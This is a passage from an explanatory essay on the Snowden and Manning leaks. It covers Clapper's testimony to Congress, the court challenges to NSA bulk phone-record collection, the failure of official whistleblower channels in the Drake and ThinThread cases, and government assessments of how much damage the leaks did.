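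In *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper's Statements About Collection on Americans* (2013), Wyden said he had sent Clapper's office the question a day in advance and given it a chance to amend the answer afterwards. Clapper did not publicly correct his testimony until after the leak.

His explanations then changed. PolitiFact recounts that in a television interview in June, he compared the question to asking a man when he was going to stop beating his wife, and said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. In a letter to the committee dated 21 June, he wrote that he had misunderstood the question and had been thinking of the content of communications that the NSA collects under Section 702, not of telephone metadata under Section 215. He called his answer "clearly erroneous" and apologised. Roll Call (2013) reported that his office released the letter on 2 July.

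The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If Clapper chose the least untruthful answer available, he seems to have known it was untrue, but the letter describes an honest mistake. The remark about inadvertent collection does fit Section 702 better than the telephone programme. Robert Litt, the top lawyer in Clapper's office, later said that Clapper had not seen the question beforehand and was distressed when his staff pointed out the error. But Litt also said he had told Wyden's staff that the office could not correct the answer publicly because the programme was classified. So even if Clapper made an honest mistake, his office knowingly left a false statement on the public record for nearly three months.

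Clapper's defenders argue that Wyden already knew the answer and was trying to force a secret into the open. Saying yes would have revealed the programme, and declining to answer might have hinted at it. They add that the committee had received full briefings, so its members were not deceived. But witnesses at open hearings often offer to answer in private, and Clapper's office had a day to prepare such a reply. The Federation of American Scientists partly blamed the committee, whose members let the false answer stand. Clapper's answer misled the public and the many members of Congress who did not know about the programme.

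In December 2013 seven House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate Clapper. The department never charged him, and the five-year deadline for charges passed in March 2018. Prosecutors would have had to prove that he knew his answer was false and gave it deliberately, and the letter about Section 702 gave him a plausible defence. They would also have been prosecuting a senior member of their own administration for protecting a programme it wanted kept secret.

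### What the open courts decided

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on 11 June 2013, six days after the *Guardian* published the Verizon order. As a Verizon customer, the ACLU could show that the government had taken its call records. Trial judges disagreed about the programme. On 16 December Richard Leon, in Washington, ruled in another case that the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment, but a higher court later set his order aside. On 27 December William Pauley, in New York, dismissed the ACLU's suit.

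On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit overturned Pauley's decision and held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, and they did not order the NSA to stop, because the law was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating its future. Congress soon voted to end bulk collection in November. Until then, the FISA Court let it continue, and Judge Michael Mosman wrote that he disagreed with the Second Circuit's reading of the law.

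The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, issued the 2020 ruling in the case of Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in Southern California. A jury had convicted him and three other men in February 2013 of sending, or conspiring to send, $10,900 to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. After Snowden's leak, officials presented the case as a success for the telephone programme. Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened its investigation of Moalin without a tip from the NSA.

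Judge Marsha Berzon and her two colleagues agreed with the Second Circuit that the programme had broken the law. They also thought it might well have violated the Fourth Amendment. The government relied on a 1979 Supreme Court decision that let police record, without a warrant, the numbers one robbery suspect dialled. Berzon replied that the NSA had collected millions of people's records for years, and that each person's records reveal more when combined with others'. For example, a woman's records may show that she phoned her sister at two in the morning, and her sister's may show a call to the woman's husband straight afterwards.

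The judges upheld the convictions anyway. They had read the classified file and found that the government had not needed Moalin's phone records to get the wiretap that produced the main evidence. They wrote that the file did not support any contrary impression created by officials' public statements. Joyce's statement could still be literally true, because a tip can restart an investigation without being used to justify a wiretap.

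### Could the courts have ruled without the leak?

*USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting call records from large phone companies. Customers sued, but the government would not confirm whether AT&T had handed over its records. A federal judge in Chicago accepted that the answer was a state secret and dismissed one of the main cases. EFF had similar trouble with its own lawsuits over NSA surveillance. Richman (2026) recalls in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast* that by 2013 EFF had spent seven years in court while the government would neither confirm nor deny its claims.

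The Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made such suits even harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702 on the day it became law, arguing that the NSA would probably intercept their calls and emails with people abroad. On 26 February 2013, two weeks before Clapper's testimony, the Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing (the right to bring a case) because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. In dissent, Stephen Breyer wrote that interception was as likely as most future events that common sense leads us to expect.

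The majority said its decision did not place Section 702 beyond challenge. It reasoned that the FISA Court would still review surveillance under the law, companies could contest the government's directives, and prosecutors would have to notify defendants if they used evidence derived from the surveillance. But later that year it emerged that prosecutors had been using such evidence without telling defendants. Similarly, Moalin and the others learned only when officials defended the programme after the leak that the NSA had collected his phone records.

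The ACLU succeeded where earlier plaintiffs had failed because the Verizon order, which the government acknowledged was genuine, proved that the NSA had the ACLU's records. The Second Circuit wrote that people in the ACLU's position knew about the orders "only because of an unprecedented leak of classified information". The president could have declassified the programme, or a phone company could have challenged it, but neither did so in seven years.

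Sack cautioned that the court was not ruling on the leak. Still, the history strongly suggests that open courts would not have reviewed the telephone programme when they did if the Verizon order had not been published. This supports disclosing the order, and perhaps the files that explained it, but not the thousands of other documents Snowden gave to journalists.

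## Why did complaints through official channels fail?

Several NSA veterans had tried the official channels years before Snowden copied any files. These channels let employees lawfully report secret wrongdoing to their superiors, inspectors general (officials who audit an agency from within and investigate complaints) and the intelligence committees of Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general, who can investigate the NSA because it belongs to the Defense Department, largely agreed with the veterans. The FBI later searched their homes, and prosecutors charged one of them under the Espionage Act.

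### ThinThread and Trailblazer

In the late 1990s the NSA was collecting more digital traffic than its analysts could use. Three of its staff, William Binney, Edward Loomis and Kirk Wiebe, worked on an in-house solution called ThinThread. It sorted data as it arrived, kept what looked useful and encrypted Americans' identities so that analysts could not see them without legal grounds. Michael Hayden, who became director in 1999, preferred Trailblazer, a much bigger project. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) describes Trailblazer as a system built largely from commercial technology, begun in fiscal year 2000 and not due to operate until 2009.

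According to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017), Hayden rejected ThinThread because lawyers doubted that it would work on a global scale and feared that it would take in too much American data. The second reason looks odd in hindsight, because within weeks of the September 2001 attacks the NSA under Hayden was collecting, on President Bush's authority, Americans' communications without court orders.

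According to a Cato Institute account sympathetic to the developers, ThinThread ended three weeks before the September 11 attacks. The team had left the NSA by the end of October, after learning that the new surveillance used ThinThread's technology without its privacy protections. The developers believed ThinThread could have prevented the attacks, but nobody can test this. ThinThread was also less finished than its admirers sometimes suggest, as evaluators were still advising the NSA in March 2002 to write user and technical documentation for it.

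### The complaint and the audit

In September 2002 Binney, Wiebe and Loomis complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, together with Diane Roark, a Republican staffer on the House Intelligence Committee who had championed ThinThread. They alleged that Trailblazer was wasting money and that the NSA had ignored solutions to urgent needs and altered or suppressed studies.

Thomas Drake, a senior executive who had joined the NSA in 2001, still worked there. Accounts differ on whether he formally joined the complaint, but he became an important source for the auditors. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* records his estimate that he visited their temporary office at NSA headquarters about 12 times in 18 months. He gave them test reports and emails, and the auditors said he helped them get information that the programmes' managers did not readily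 provide.

The audit, finished in December 2004, supported the complaint's central point. *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*, published by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes the main findings. The auditors found that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the available data. They warned that the result might be less capable, take longer and cost significantly more. Many of the people they interviewed asked them to withhold their names for fear of reprisal.

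The NSA rejected two of the audit's six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Its director replied that the world's leading code experts had assessed the situation and were confident in what the agency was doing. The NSA cancelled Trailblazer in 2006. The amount it had spent on the program was still a state secret seven years later, according to Type Investigations' *Obama's Crackdown on Whistle-Blowers* (2013). The public could not read the audit until 2011, when POGO obtained a heavily redacted copy.

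The complainants had won their argument about waste, but the allegations and the main published findings concerned money and management, not whether the NSA was illegally spying on Americans. Drake took his concern about illegal spying to senior NSA officials and then to Congress. He has said that an NSA lawyer told him the surveillance was legal and the White House had approved it. In Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation*, a former adviser to Representative Rush Holt wrote that ThinThread's developers had also approached both intelligence committees about the project after the attacks, and that neither followed up.

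### The raids and Drake's prosecution

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed part of Bush's warrantless surveillance, and the FBI began looking for its sources. People who had already complained about the NSA were obvious suspects. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, but prosecutors never charged any of them. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had tipped off the newspaper.

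Agents searched Drake's home on 28 November 2007. He had been in contact with a *Baltimore Sun* reporter who wrote about the NSA's troubles in 2006. The Department of Defense Inspector General says Drake admitted giving the reporter unclassified information and information marked for official use only, and acknowledged that some of what he passed on might have been classified. Because he had gone outside official channels before the search, his case does not clearly show the government punishing someone only for using those channels.

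The NSA suspended Drake's access to secrets and recalled him from a teaching post. In April 2008 it moved to revoke his clearance and dismiss him, and he resigned two days later. A grand jury indicted him in April 2010 on ten felony counts. Five were Espionage Act charges for keeping national defence information, and the others alleged obstruction and false statements. None charged him with giving secrets to the reporter. According to POGO, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents related to his help to the auditors.

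Prosecutors dropped all ten felony charges in June 2011, days before the trial, after rulings by Judge Richard Bennett that would have required them to reveal more classified evidence than the government would accept. Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised use of a government computer, and Bennett sentenced him to a year's probation and community service. Bennett called it unconscionable that the government had waited more than two years after the search to charge him. By then Drake had lost his career and most of his money.

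Drake also complained of reprisal, and the inspector general's office investigated. It agreed that his help to the auditors was legally protected, but it examined only the NSA's actions against him in 2007 and 2008. It decided that changes to his duties in 2004 and 2005, which he said had marginalised him, were too old to investigate. It cleared the officials who suspended him because they had not known of his role in the audit and had followed normal practice once they heard about the FBI's search. *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (2015), a press release carried by Common Dreams, objected that the office had reviewed only five months of a ten-year complaint. The investigators also took the FBI's suspicion of Drake as their starting point and did not examine whether his help to the auditors had contributed to it.

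### John Crane's allegation

John Crane, an assistant inspector general at the Pentagon who lost his job in 2013, later alleged that his colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department, withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence after the indictment, and lied about it to a federal judge. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) summarises his claims, which the journalist Mark Hertsgaard had published.

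The Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees, took part of this seriously. In March 2016 it found a "substantial likelihood" that Crane's information showed possible violations of law, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Officials Now Under Justice Department Probe* (2016). That finding is the requirement for ordering an investigation and does not mean the office believed him. The Justice Department's inspector general then investigated.

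Much of the dispute concerned missing audit papers. South China Morning Post's *Pentagon likely destroyed evidence in NSA whistle-blower case* recounts that, during Drake's prosecution, the Justice Department told the judge that the inspector general's office had destroyed most of the paper records of his cooperation under a standard policy. Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018) reports that investigators found no evidence of improper destruction, though reviewers had worried about whether staff followed the rules for preserving documents. Crane criticized the investigation as a way to shield inspectors general from scrutiny.

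Nobody has publicly confirmed or refuted Crane's claim about Drake's name. Crane was well placed to know, but the evidence is still largely his word. The law also protects complainants less firmly than many might assume. An inspector general may reveal a complainant's identity if doing so is "unavoidable" in an investigation. Since 2010 the law has also expressly allowed the inspector general for the whole intelligence community to give the name to Justice Department officials deciding whether to prosecute.

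Snowden told the *Guardian* that Drake's treatment was on his mind when he chose to go outside normal channels. He also said colleagues and supervisors had warned him that raising his concerns was "playing with fire".

### What the law offered in 2013

Congress left intelligence staff out of the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most other federal employees. In 1998 it gave them a separate procedure, explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024).

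An employee or contractor with an "urgent concern" takes it to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and send it to the head of the agency. The head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects or misreports the complaint, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions for protecting secrets. The 1998 act did not forbid punishing the employee for complaining, and no court could review how the agency handled the complaint.

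President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 on 10 October 2012, three months after Snowden began copying files in bulk. *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012) attributed the directive to Congress's continuing failure to protect intelligence staff by law. The directive barred agencies from retaliating against whistleblowers through their jobs or security clearances. Employees could appeal to an inspector general and then request a review by a three-member panel, but the agency head could reject the panel's recommendation.

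The directive did not mention contractors, so it gave Snowden no clear protection if his employer dismissed him for using the 1998 procedure. He could still have used that procedure lawfully, and he overstated the gap when he told the European Parliament that contractors had "no proper channels". But even the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, was unsure of the rules. In March 2014 he emailed his deputy to ask whether contractors had a whistleblower procedure.

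The NSA had not advertised its own complaint channel well. Before the leak, the inspector general's regular notices asked staff to report waste, fraud, mismanagement and abuse of authority. A notice in spring 2014 added possible violations of law.

### Complaining about an approved programme

Officials have argued that Snowden should have used these channels anyway. Fortune's *Edward Snowden Might Have Had No Choice But to Leak to the Media* (2016) quotes George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, as saying in 2014, "Snowden could have come to me." Obama and Hillary Clinton also said he could have complained internally and been heard.

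If Snowden had gone to Ellard about the telephone records programme, Ellard would have found that the NSA's leaders ran it, the FISA Court had repeatedly approved it and the intelligence committees knew about it. The 1998 act covers serious violations of law but excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and Ellard could reasonably have put the complaint in that category. Snowden could then have gone to the committees, but he would have told them little they did not already know.

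A complaint about James Clapper's testimony would have fitted the law better, because the legal definition of an urgent concern includes a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity. But the members who would have received that complaint already knew his answer was false. A spokesman for Senator Ron Wyden told VICE News that agency leaders, inspectors general and the committees all knew about mass surveillance, and that nobody fixed the problem until it became public.

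An inspector general can compare what an agency does with the rules it is supposed to follow. The Trailblazer auditors, for example, checked the project against the Pentagon's purchasing rules and the NSA's stated needs. This kind of comparison works much less well when the complaint is that the people who interpret the rules have misread them.

The best argument on the official side is that an employee's complaint should not overturn a programme that judges and elected representatives have approved, because millions of people with clearances cannot each have the right to overrule that decision. This is a good reason to protect most secrets, but a weaker defence of the telephone programme, because most members of Congress knew little about it and an appeals court later found that Section 215 did not authorise it. An insider who was right about the law in 2013 could still have had no independent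 official left to persuade.

### Did Snowden raise his concerns?

Snowden told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported "clearly problematic programs" to more than ten officials and that none of them acted. He made much the same claim on NBC that May. On 29 May the government released an email that it said was the only relevant one it had found.

Snowden sent the email to the NSA's lawyers on 5 April 2013, while he was training to be an analyst. A training slide seemed to rank presidential orders equally with statutes, and he asked whether that was correct. A lawyer replied that such orders have the force of law but cannot override a statute, and invited him to call. There is no record that he did. The question was somewhat relevant to his later disclosures, since the NSA ran MUSCULAR under a presidential order, but the email did not criticise any programme.

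VICE News sued for the NSA's records and obtained more than 800 pages. They show that Snowden, upset at failing a test on Section 702, had also gone to a compliance trainer's desk that April and complained of trick questions. Five days after the email's release, a senior official apologised to the NSA's new director, Admiral Michael Rogers, for not telling him about this visit and another contact. Officials also admitted privately that they could not guarantee they had found everything. Some co-workers remembered Snowden talking about the Constitution and online privacy, but none recalled him mentioning a specific NSA programme.

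VICE News reported in a headline that Snowden had tried to tell the NSA about his concerns. Hennessey (2016), in *VICE's Vice*, replied that the records showed no such attempt. She was an NSA lawyer at the time but did not work on the Snowden case. She argued that the agency's doubts about its search reflected ordinary caution, but conceded that failing to tell its leaders about the other contacts was a serious mistake.

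Hennessey is right on the main point. Snowden said the release omitted his correspondence with the compliance office, but none has surfaced, even from Snowden himself, who copied an enormous number of files. He may have complained in conversation, and colleagues who listened would have had good reason not to admit it to investigators.

The dates are a bigger problem for his account, because he had contacted Glenn Greenwald four months before he sent the email. The email therefore cannot show that he went to the press only after the lawyers failed him. He also knew how to approach an inspector general. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he had contacted the CIA's inspector general in November 2006, less than three months after joining the agency, because he thought his supervisor was treating him unfairly.

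### Manning and the detained Iraqis

Manning described making only one specific complaint to a superior, about the 15 people detained over a pamphlet. In her plea statement, she said the Army asked her in early March 2010 to look into the case. She had the pamphlet translated and found that it criticised corruption in Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government. She found no links between the detainees and militant groups. When she reported this, an officer told her to drop it and help the police find more of the print shops.

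Manning said she sent the papers to WikiLeaks because she feared that the police would torture the people she helped them find. But she had uploaded the war logs a month earlier, so the rejection of her complaint cannot explain why she began leaking.

As a soldier, Manning also had options that Snowden lacked. Military law protects service members who take a complaint to an inspector general or any member of Congress, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the law provides no procedure for protecting classified information in such complaints. Manning did not describe trying either option.

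### Protections since the leaks

In July 2014 Congress wrote the main protections of Obama's directive into law and explicitly protected employees who made disclosures to the intelligence committees, but it again left out contractors. Robert Litt, Clapper's lawyer, later explained that the government could not change a contractor's relationship with his employer.

Congress closed much of the gap in January 2018, when the act that renewed Section 702 also prohibited retaliation against contractors through their jobs or clearances. ODNI's guide for staff, *What Are My IC Protections?*, lists contractors as covered by both protections. Someone in Snowden's position would therefore have better legal protection today, but only for complaints made through approved channels. Employees who say they lost a clearance in reprisal still have to rely mainly on inspectors general and agency heads, because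 the 2014 law gave them no right to sue.

Officials could also delay a complaint's delivery to Congress. In August 2019, an intelligence employee reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after White House lawyers raised executive privilege, and Justice Department lawyers then advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they received it in late September. In 2022, Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

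That authority depends on the independence of the people who hold it. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon, who had previously been the NSA's inspector general. That September, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

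## How much damage did the leaks do?

Nobody has publicly linked a death to either leak. Both leaks exposed people, methods and plans that the government had good reason to protect. A few losses are well documented, such as ambassadors having to leave their posts. The case for much worse damage rests largely on evidence that officials have kept secret.

### What a damage assessment can count

A damage assessment is a government study of what a leak exposed and what harm followed or could follow. It can count four different things:

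- Exposure: the secrets that left the government's control
- Access: the secrets that an adversary probably saw
- Loss: the sources, operations or relationships that the leak cost the government
- Repair: the money and time that agencies spend on replacing methods and moving people

A leaked file might explain how soldiers search a road for bombs. Posting the file online exposes the method immediately, but insurgents may never read it, or may have already learned the method by watching a patrol. If they later bury their bombs differently, the Army still has to work out whether the file was the reason. Exposure is the easiest to count because the government has its own copies of the files. Most people mean loss when they talk about damage, and measuring loss requires judging what would have happened without the leak.

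Officials have often measured how much information was exposed and then talked about how much harm was done. In January 2014 the Pentagon sent Congress a page of talking points on Snowden, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later released. They said that much of the information had "the potential to gravely impact" national security. They also said the leaks had already tipped off adversaries and hurt allies, but gave no example of either.

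The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee said a classified Pentagon report from the same period had found that the leaks "could gravely impact" national security. The chairman, Mike Rogers, said Snowden's actions were "likely to have lethal consequences for our troops in the field". When the committee released its full review in December 2016, Representative Lynn Westmoreland stated as fact that Snowden had reduced allies' ability to counter terrorist attacks. Rogers and Westmoreland had both seen classified material and may have known more than they could say, but neither gave an example.

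### The Pentagon's review of the war logs

Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered a review on 28 July 2010, three days after WikiLeaks published the Afghan logs. Brigadier General Robert Carr of the Defense Intelligence Agency led the Information Review Task Force, which went through more than 740,000 records with help from over 20 agencies.

Gates told the task force to look for military plans, intelligence sources and anything that put troops in immediate danger. He also asked it to look for civilian casualties that the government had not made public and insulting remarks about Afghan culture or Islam. In its final report, dated 15 June 2011, the task force warned that the press or adversaries could use unreported incidents to weaken support for the war. An April 2011 briefing included a British Royal Navy medic who had applied to become a conscientious objector after reading the Afghan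 logs. Losing public support harms a government at war, but that harm is very different from the exposure of an informant, and Manning had wanted people to debate the wars.

The most detailed published count of exposure is in a January 2011 study by the Joint IED Defeat Organization, the Pentagon body that worked against roadside bombs. Analysts used software to sort 111,000 Iraq reports about such bombs, and about 44,000, or 40 percent, were classed as compromises. The analysts also read a random sample of 1,890 reports and classed 36 percent of them as compromises.

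| Severity | Reports | What a report could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| High | About 14,000 | How the coalition collected intelligence, or what it knew about insurgents' connections |
| Medium | About 19,000 | Tactics that insurgents might observe and possibly counter |
| Low | About 11,000 | Tactics that insurgents could easily observe but not easily counter |

About 1,790 of the high-severity reports fell into a category for local informants. This figure is not a count of informants' names published by WikiLeaks, which had removed names from the Iraq logs, because the analysts worked from records that the military supplied. Less than three months after the Iraq release, the study predicted that insurgents would change their tactics and that the release of names would lead to more intimidation or assassination.

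The evidence that America's enemies saw the files is firmer. In early August, according to the task force, intercepted communications showed that an insurgent leader had ordered his subordinates to receive leaked documents about operations in Afghanistan. At Manning's trial, both sides accepted that Osama bin Laden had asked an associate for the leaked military files and received some of them.

### Did the war logs get anyone killed?

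Days after the Afghan release, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said WikiLeaks might already have the blood of a soldier or an Afghan family on its hands. Three years later, on 31 July 2013, prosecutors called Carr as their first witness at Manning's sentencing hearing. He said he knew of one death, an Afghan the Taliban said they had killed because of the logs. Under questioning, he conceded that the man's name was not in the logs. Colonel Lind struck his testimony about the death, as Nextgov's *The Government Can't Connect a Single Death to Bradley Manning's Leaks* (2013) recounts.

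Carr said he had never heard of anyone killed because the Afghan logs named them as a source. He knew of no such death in Iraq either, according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names*. Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths* gives some possible reasons. The names were in the Roman alphabet, which made them harder for local readers to search. Some of the people named had died before the leak, and others were insurgents. Officials also credited their own precautions, including the government's decision to notify the people named, though Carr said it could not find all of them.

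Carr described other losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manning’s disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013). He said that sources "quit talking to us," that the leaked assessments of Guantanamo prisoners stalled talks about sending detainees to other countries, and that the logs revealed details of American supply lines. His deputy, John Kirchhofer, described angry meetings with NATO partners. Both men had supervised the review and their claims are plausible, but in open court they gave little detail that an outsider could check.

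An Australian defence review of the Afghan logs found no direct significant harm to Australia's national interests and no clearly identifiable local sources, according to Scoop's *Outcomes Of Wikileaks Investigation*.

The lack of a confirmed death is fairly strong evidence that the logs did not cause a wave of reprisals, because prosecutors had three years to find a case and a strong motive to present one. It is weaker evidence that nobody died, because insurgents killed many suspected informers in Afghanistan without explaining how they had chosen them. In February 2020, at Julian Assange's extradition hearing in London, a lawyer for the United States said that some people named in the leaked files had later disappeared, but that the government could not prove the leak was the reason. When Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024, the judge noted that prosecutors had identified no personal victim,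 and inferred that the publications had caused no known physical injury.

### What the 2011 report concluded

BuzzFeed News obtained the task force's final report through a lawsuit and published it in 2017, with more than half blacked out. Prosecutors had quoted parts of it at Manning's court-martial, but her lawyers were not allowed to read it. According to BuzzFeed News, the report found that the disclosures were largely insignificant and had caused no real harm to American interests.

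The text does not support such a broad reading. Its best-known sentence predicts that the Iraq files would have "no direct personal impact" on current and former senior American leaders in Iraq. That prediction was based on a search for the names of top commanders, which found two reports mentioning General David Petraeus and one mentioning General Ricardo Sanchez. It was not an assessment of the Iraq logs as a whole, let alone the diplomatic cables.

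In a passage on Afghanistan, the report says the release of information about intelligence sources and methods had no significant "strategic impact", but in the same sentence it warns of potentially serious damage to informants, the Afghan population and the interception of communications. Its summary says the leaks had put cooperating Afghans, Iraqis and others at increased risk. The leaked files also contained personal details of 23 American soldiers, including their Social Security numbers, and the Army notified all of them.

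In 2019 BuzzFeed News published more than 300 pages of related assessments in *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*. Its account of them gave more space to the danger to local people. Together, the released papers describe a serious risk to some individuals and little lasting effect on the wars. They do not show how often that risk led to harm.

### The diplomatic cables

The war logs could help insurgents find informants, while the cables could end an ambassador's career or show a government which of its citizens had been talking to the American embassy.

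On 30 November 2010, two days after the first cables appeared, Gates called the leak embarrassing and awkward but said the consequences for foreign policy would be "fairly modest". He argued that governments dealt with the United States because it was in their interest, not because they trusted it to keep secrets. He thought descriptions of the leak as a disaster were "fairly significantly overwrought". In January 2011 Reuters reported that officials were privately telling Congress much the same thing.

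Gates was largely right about relations between governments. But he spoke nine months before the full, unredacted set of cables came out, so his remark is little help in judging what happened to the people those cables identified.

Some of the diplomatic losses are easy to trace. The American ambassador to Mexico resigned in March 2011 after his criticism of the Mexican army angered President Felipe Calderón, and Ecuador expelled the American ambassador the next month over a cable about police corruption. Other effects are harder to measure. Belgium's foreign minister said publicly that much of the material was already known, according to a task force memo, but two weeks later he said another foreign minister had refused to answer a question for fear of reading about the conversation on the internet.

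The cables also led to threats against individuals. In July 2011 the American embassy in Cambodia reported to Washington, in the subject line of a message, that a person named in a leaked cable had received threats by phone. Officials blacked out the rest of the message. That September the Ethiopian journalist Argaw Ashine fled his country after the authorities questioned him about a cable that named him.

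In December 2010 WikiLeaks published a cable listing about 300 foreign sites that American officials considered critical to the United States. State Department staff rushed to warn embassies. Nobody has publicly tied an attack to the list.

The 2011 assessment is not enough to determine how much harm the cables did. Officials withheld nearly all of its chapter on them, and the task force had finished its work before WikiLeaks released the full collection.

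### The Pentagon's worst case for Snowden

The Pentagon set up a second task force on 11 July 2013 to examine the military files that Snowden had copied. In an initial assessment that December, the Defense Intelligence Agency called the scope of the compromised knowledge about American intelligence capabilities "staggering", but it withheld almost all the supporting evidence. The assessment covered defence material from outside the NSA, not the surveillance programmes reported in the newspapers.

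The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies assessed the damage differently, as the House Intelligence Committee explained in 2016. The Pentagon reviewed every file that officials believed Snowden had removed, to find the greatest damage the files could cause. The intelligence agencies assessed only the files that had appeared in the media. They set aside a second group, which Snowden had probably collected along with the published files and which they believed journalists held. As of May 2016, they had no plans to assess that group or the remaining files.

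The committee worried that the agencies were missing most of the damage, but the two methods suit different purposes. A commander who learns that a war plan may be in Moscow has to decide whether to change it and cannot wait for proof, so it makes sense to assume the worst. That assumption is a poor basis for judging what damage Snowden actually did to national security, because it treats every copied file as if an enemy had read it.

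By June 2016 the Pentagon had listed 13 high-risk issues. Eight concerned military capabilities that officials did not name. The committee gave a conditional warning that American troops would face greater danger in a future war "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information". The Intercept pointed out that the 13 issues were blacked out.

The committee found that most of the files concerned military and intelligence matters, not privacy. That counts heavily against Snowden if a foreign government obtained the whole collection. If most of the files never left his control, the main harm from them was having to plan for the possibility that they had left it.

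The committee said the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing the damage and would eventually spend billions, though no agency had calculated a total. A 2015 study estimated what the NSA and the CIA would spend over two years to rebuild their ability to intercept communications, but officials withheld the figure.

### Intelligence lost after publication

In September 2015, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, gave a rare public example of a specific loss. He said the Afghan government had shut down an intelligence programme the day after it was exposed, and called it the most important source of warning for Americans in Afghanistan. He was apparently referring to a system that recorded almost all of the country's phone calls. The Intercept had described the system in May 2014 from Snowden's files, but withheld Afghanistan's name because it feared violence.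 WikiLeaks named the country four days later.

If Clapper's account is right, this was a serious loss, and it fits the committee's statement that the leaks had ended intelligence streams that saved American lives. It also shows how much Snowden's plan depended on other people's restraint. He had let the journalists decide what to publish, but he could not control what anyone else published.

Journalists made mistakes too. In January 2014 the *New York Times* posted a document so poorly redacted that readers could recover an NSA employee's name and details of an operation against al-Qaeda in the Iraqi city of Mosul. Snowden later acknowledged that the error was serious. No public evidence shows what harm followed.

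### Did terrorists change their behaviour?

British intelligence chiefs argued most forcefully that the Snowden leaks had helped terrorists. In October 2013 Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said that revealing GCHQ's reach and limits handed the advantage to terrorists. The next month Sir John Sawers, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, told a parliamentary committee that al-Qaeda was "lapping it up". Sir Iain Lobban, GCHQ's director, told the same hearing that his staff had seen terrorist groups discussing how to avoid communication methods they now thought vulnerable, and offered to give the details in private.

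Two studies published in 2014 tested part of the claim and reached conflicting conclusions. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company with investment from the CIA's venture-capital arm, examined encryption software made for jihadists. Al-Qaeda's supporters had relied mainly on one program since 2007. Recorded Future found that three organisations released new tools within three to five months of the first Snowden stories, and concluded that the leaks had probably sped up their work.

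Flashpoint Global Partners, a security consultancy, examined releases of jihadist encryption software and discussions of encryption on jihadist forums. It found no significant change in the underlying encryption methods and little sign that Snowden had increased interest in encryption. It also noted that jihadists had assumed for years that governments were watching them, and that one group had released a new chat-encryption tool in February 2013, four months before Snowden's leaks.

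Flashpoint has the better case on software. Recorded Future's dates are suggestive, but three releases are a small sample, and the Islamic State, which made one of the tools, was expanding quickly at the time for unrelated reasons. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier also argued that homemade encryption might help the NSA, because amateurs tend to make mistakes that established products avoid. Neither study could show whether terrorists had stopped using a particular phone network or email service, which was closer to what Lobban described.

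The damage from Snowden's disclosures is hard to separate from the damage done by another leak. In August 2013 news organisations revealed that the United States had intercepted messages between al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, and the head of its Yemeni branch. In September the *New York Times* reported that terrorists' use of a major communications channel had dropped sharply after that leak. Officials told the newspaper that the leak had done more immediate damage to counterterrorism than all of Snowden's documents. An analyst who saw terrorists communicating less that autumn could easily have attributed the change to Snowden's disclosures by mistake.

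In 2016 Clapper claimed more broadly that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. The agencies would then have lost some intelligence even if no terrorist had read the documents, because everyone's communications through ordinary products became harder to intercept. The committee, more careful than much of the public debate, said that some of the disclosures had "exacerbated and accelerated existing trends", which implies that part of the loss would have come anyway.

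### Did Russia or China get the files?

Foreign governments can read everything the press has published. Whether they obtained anything more is uncertain.

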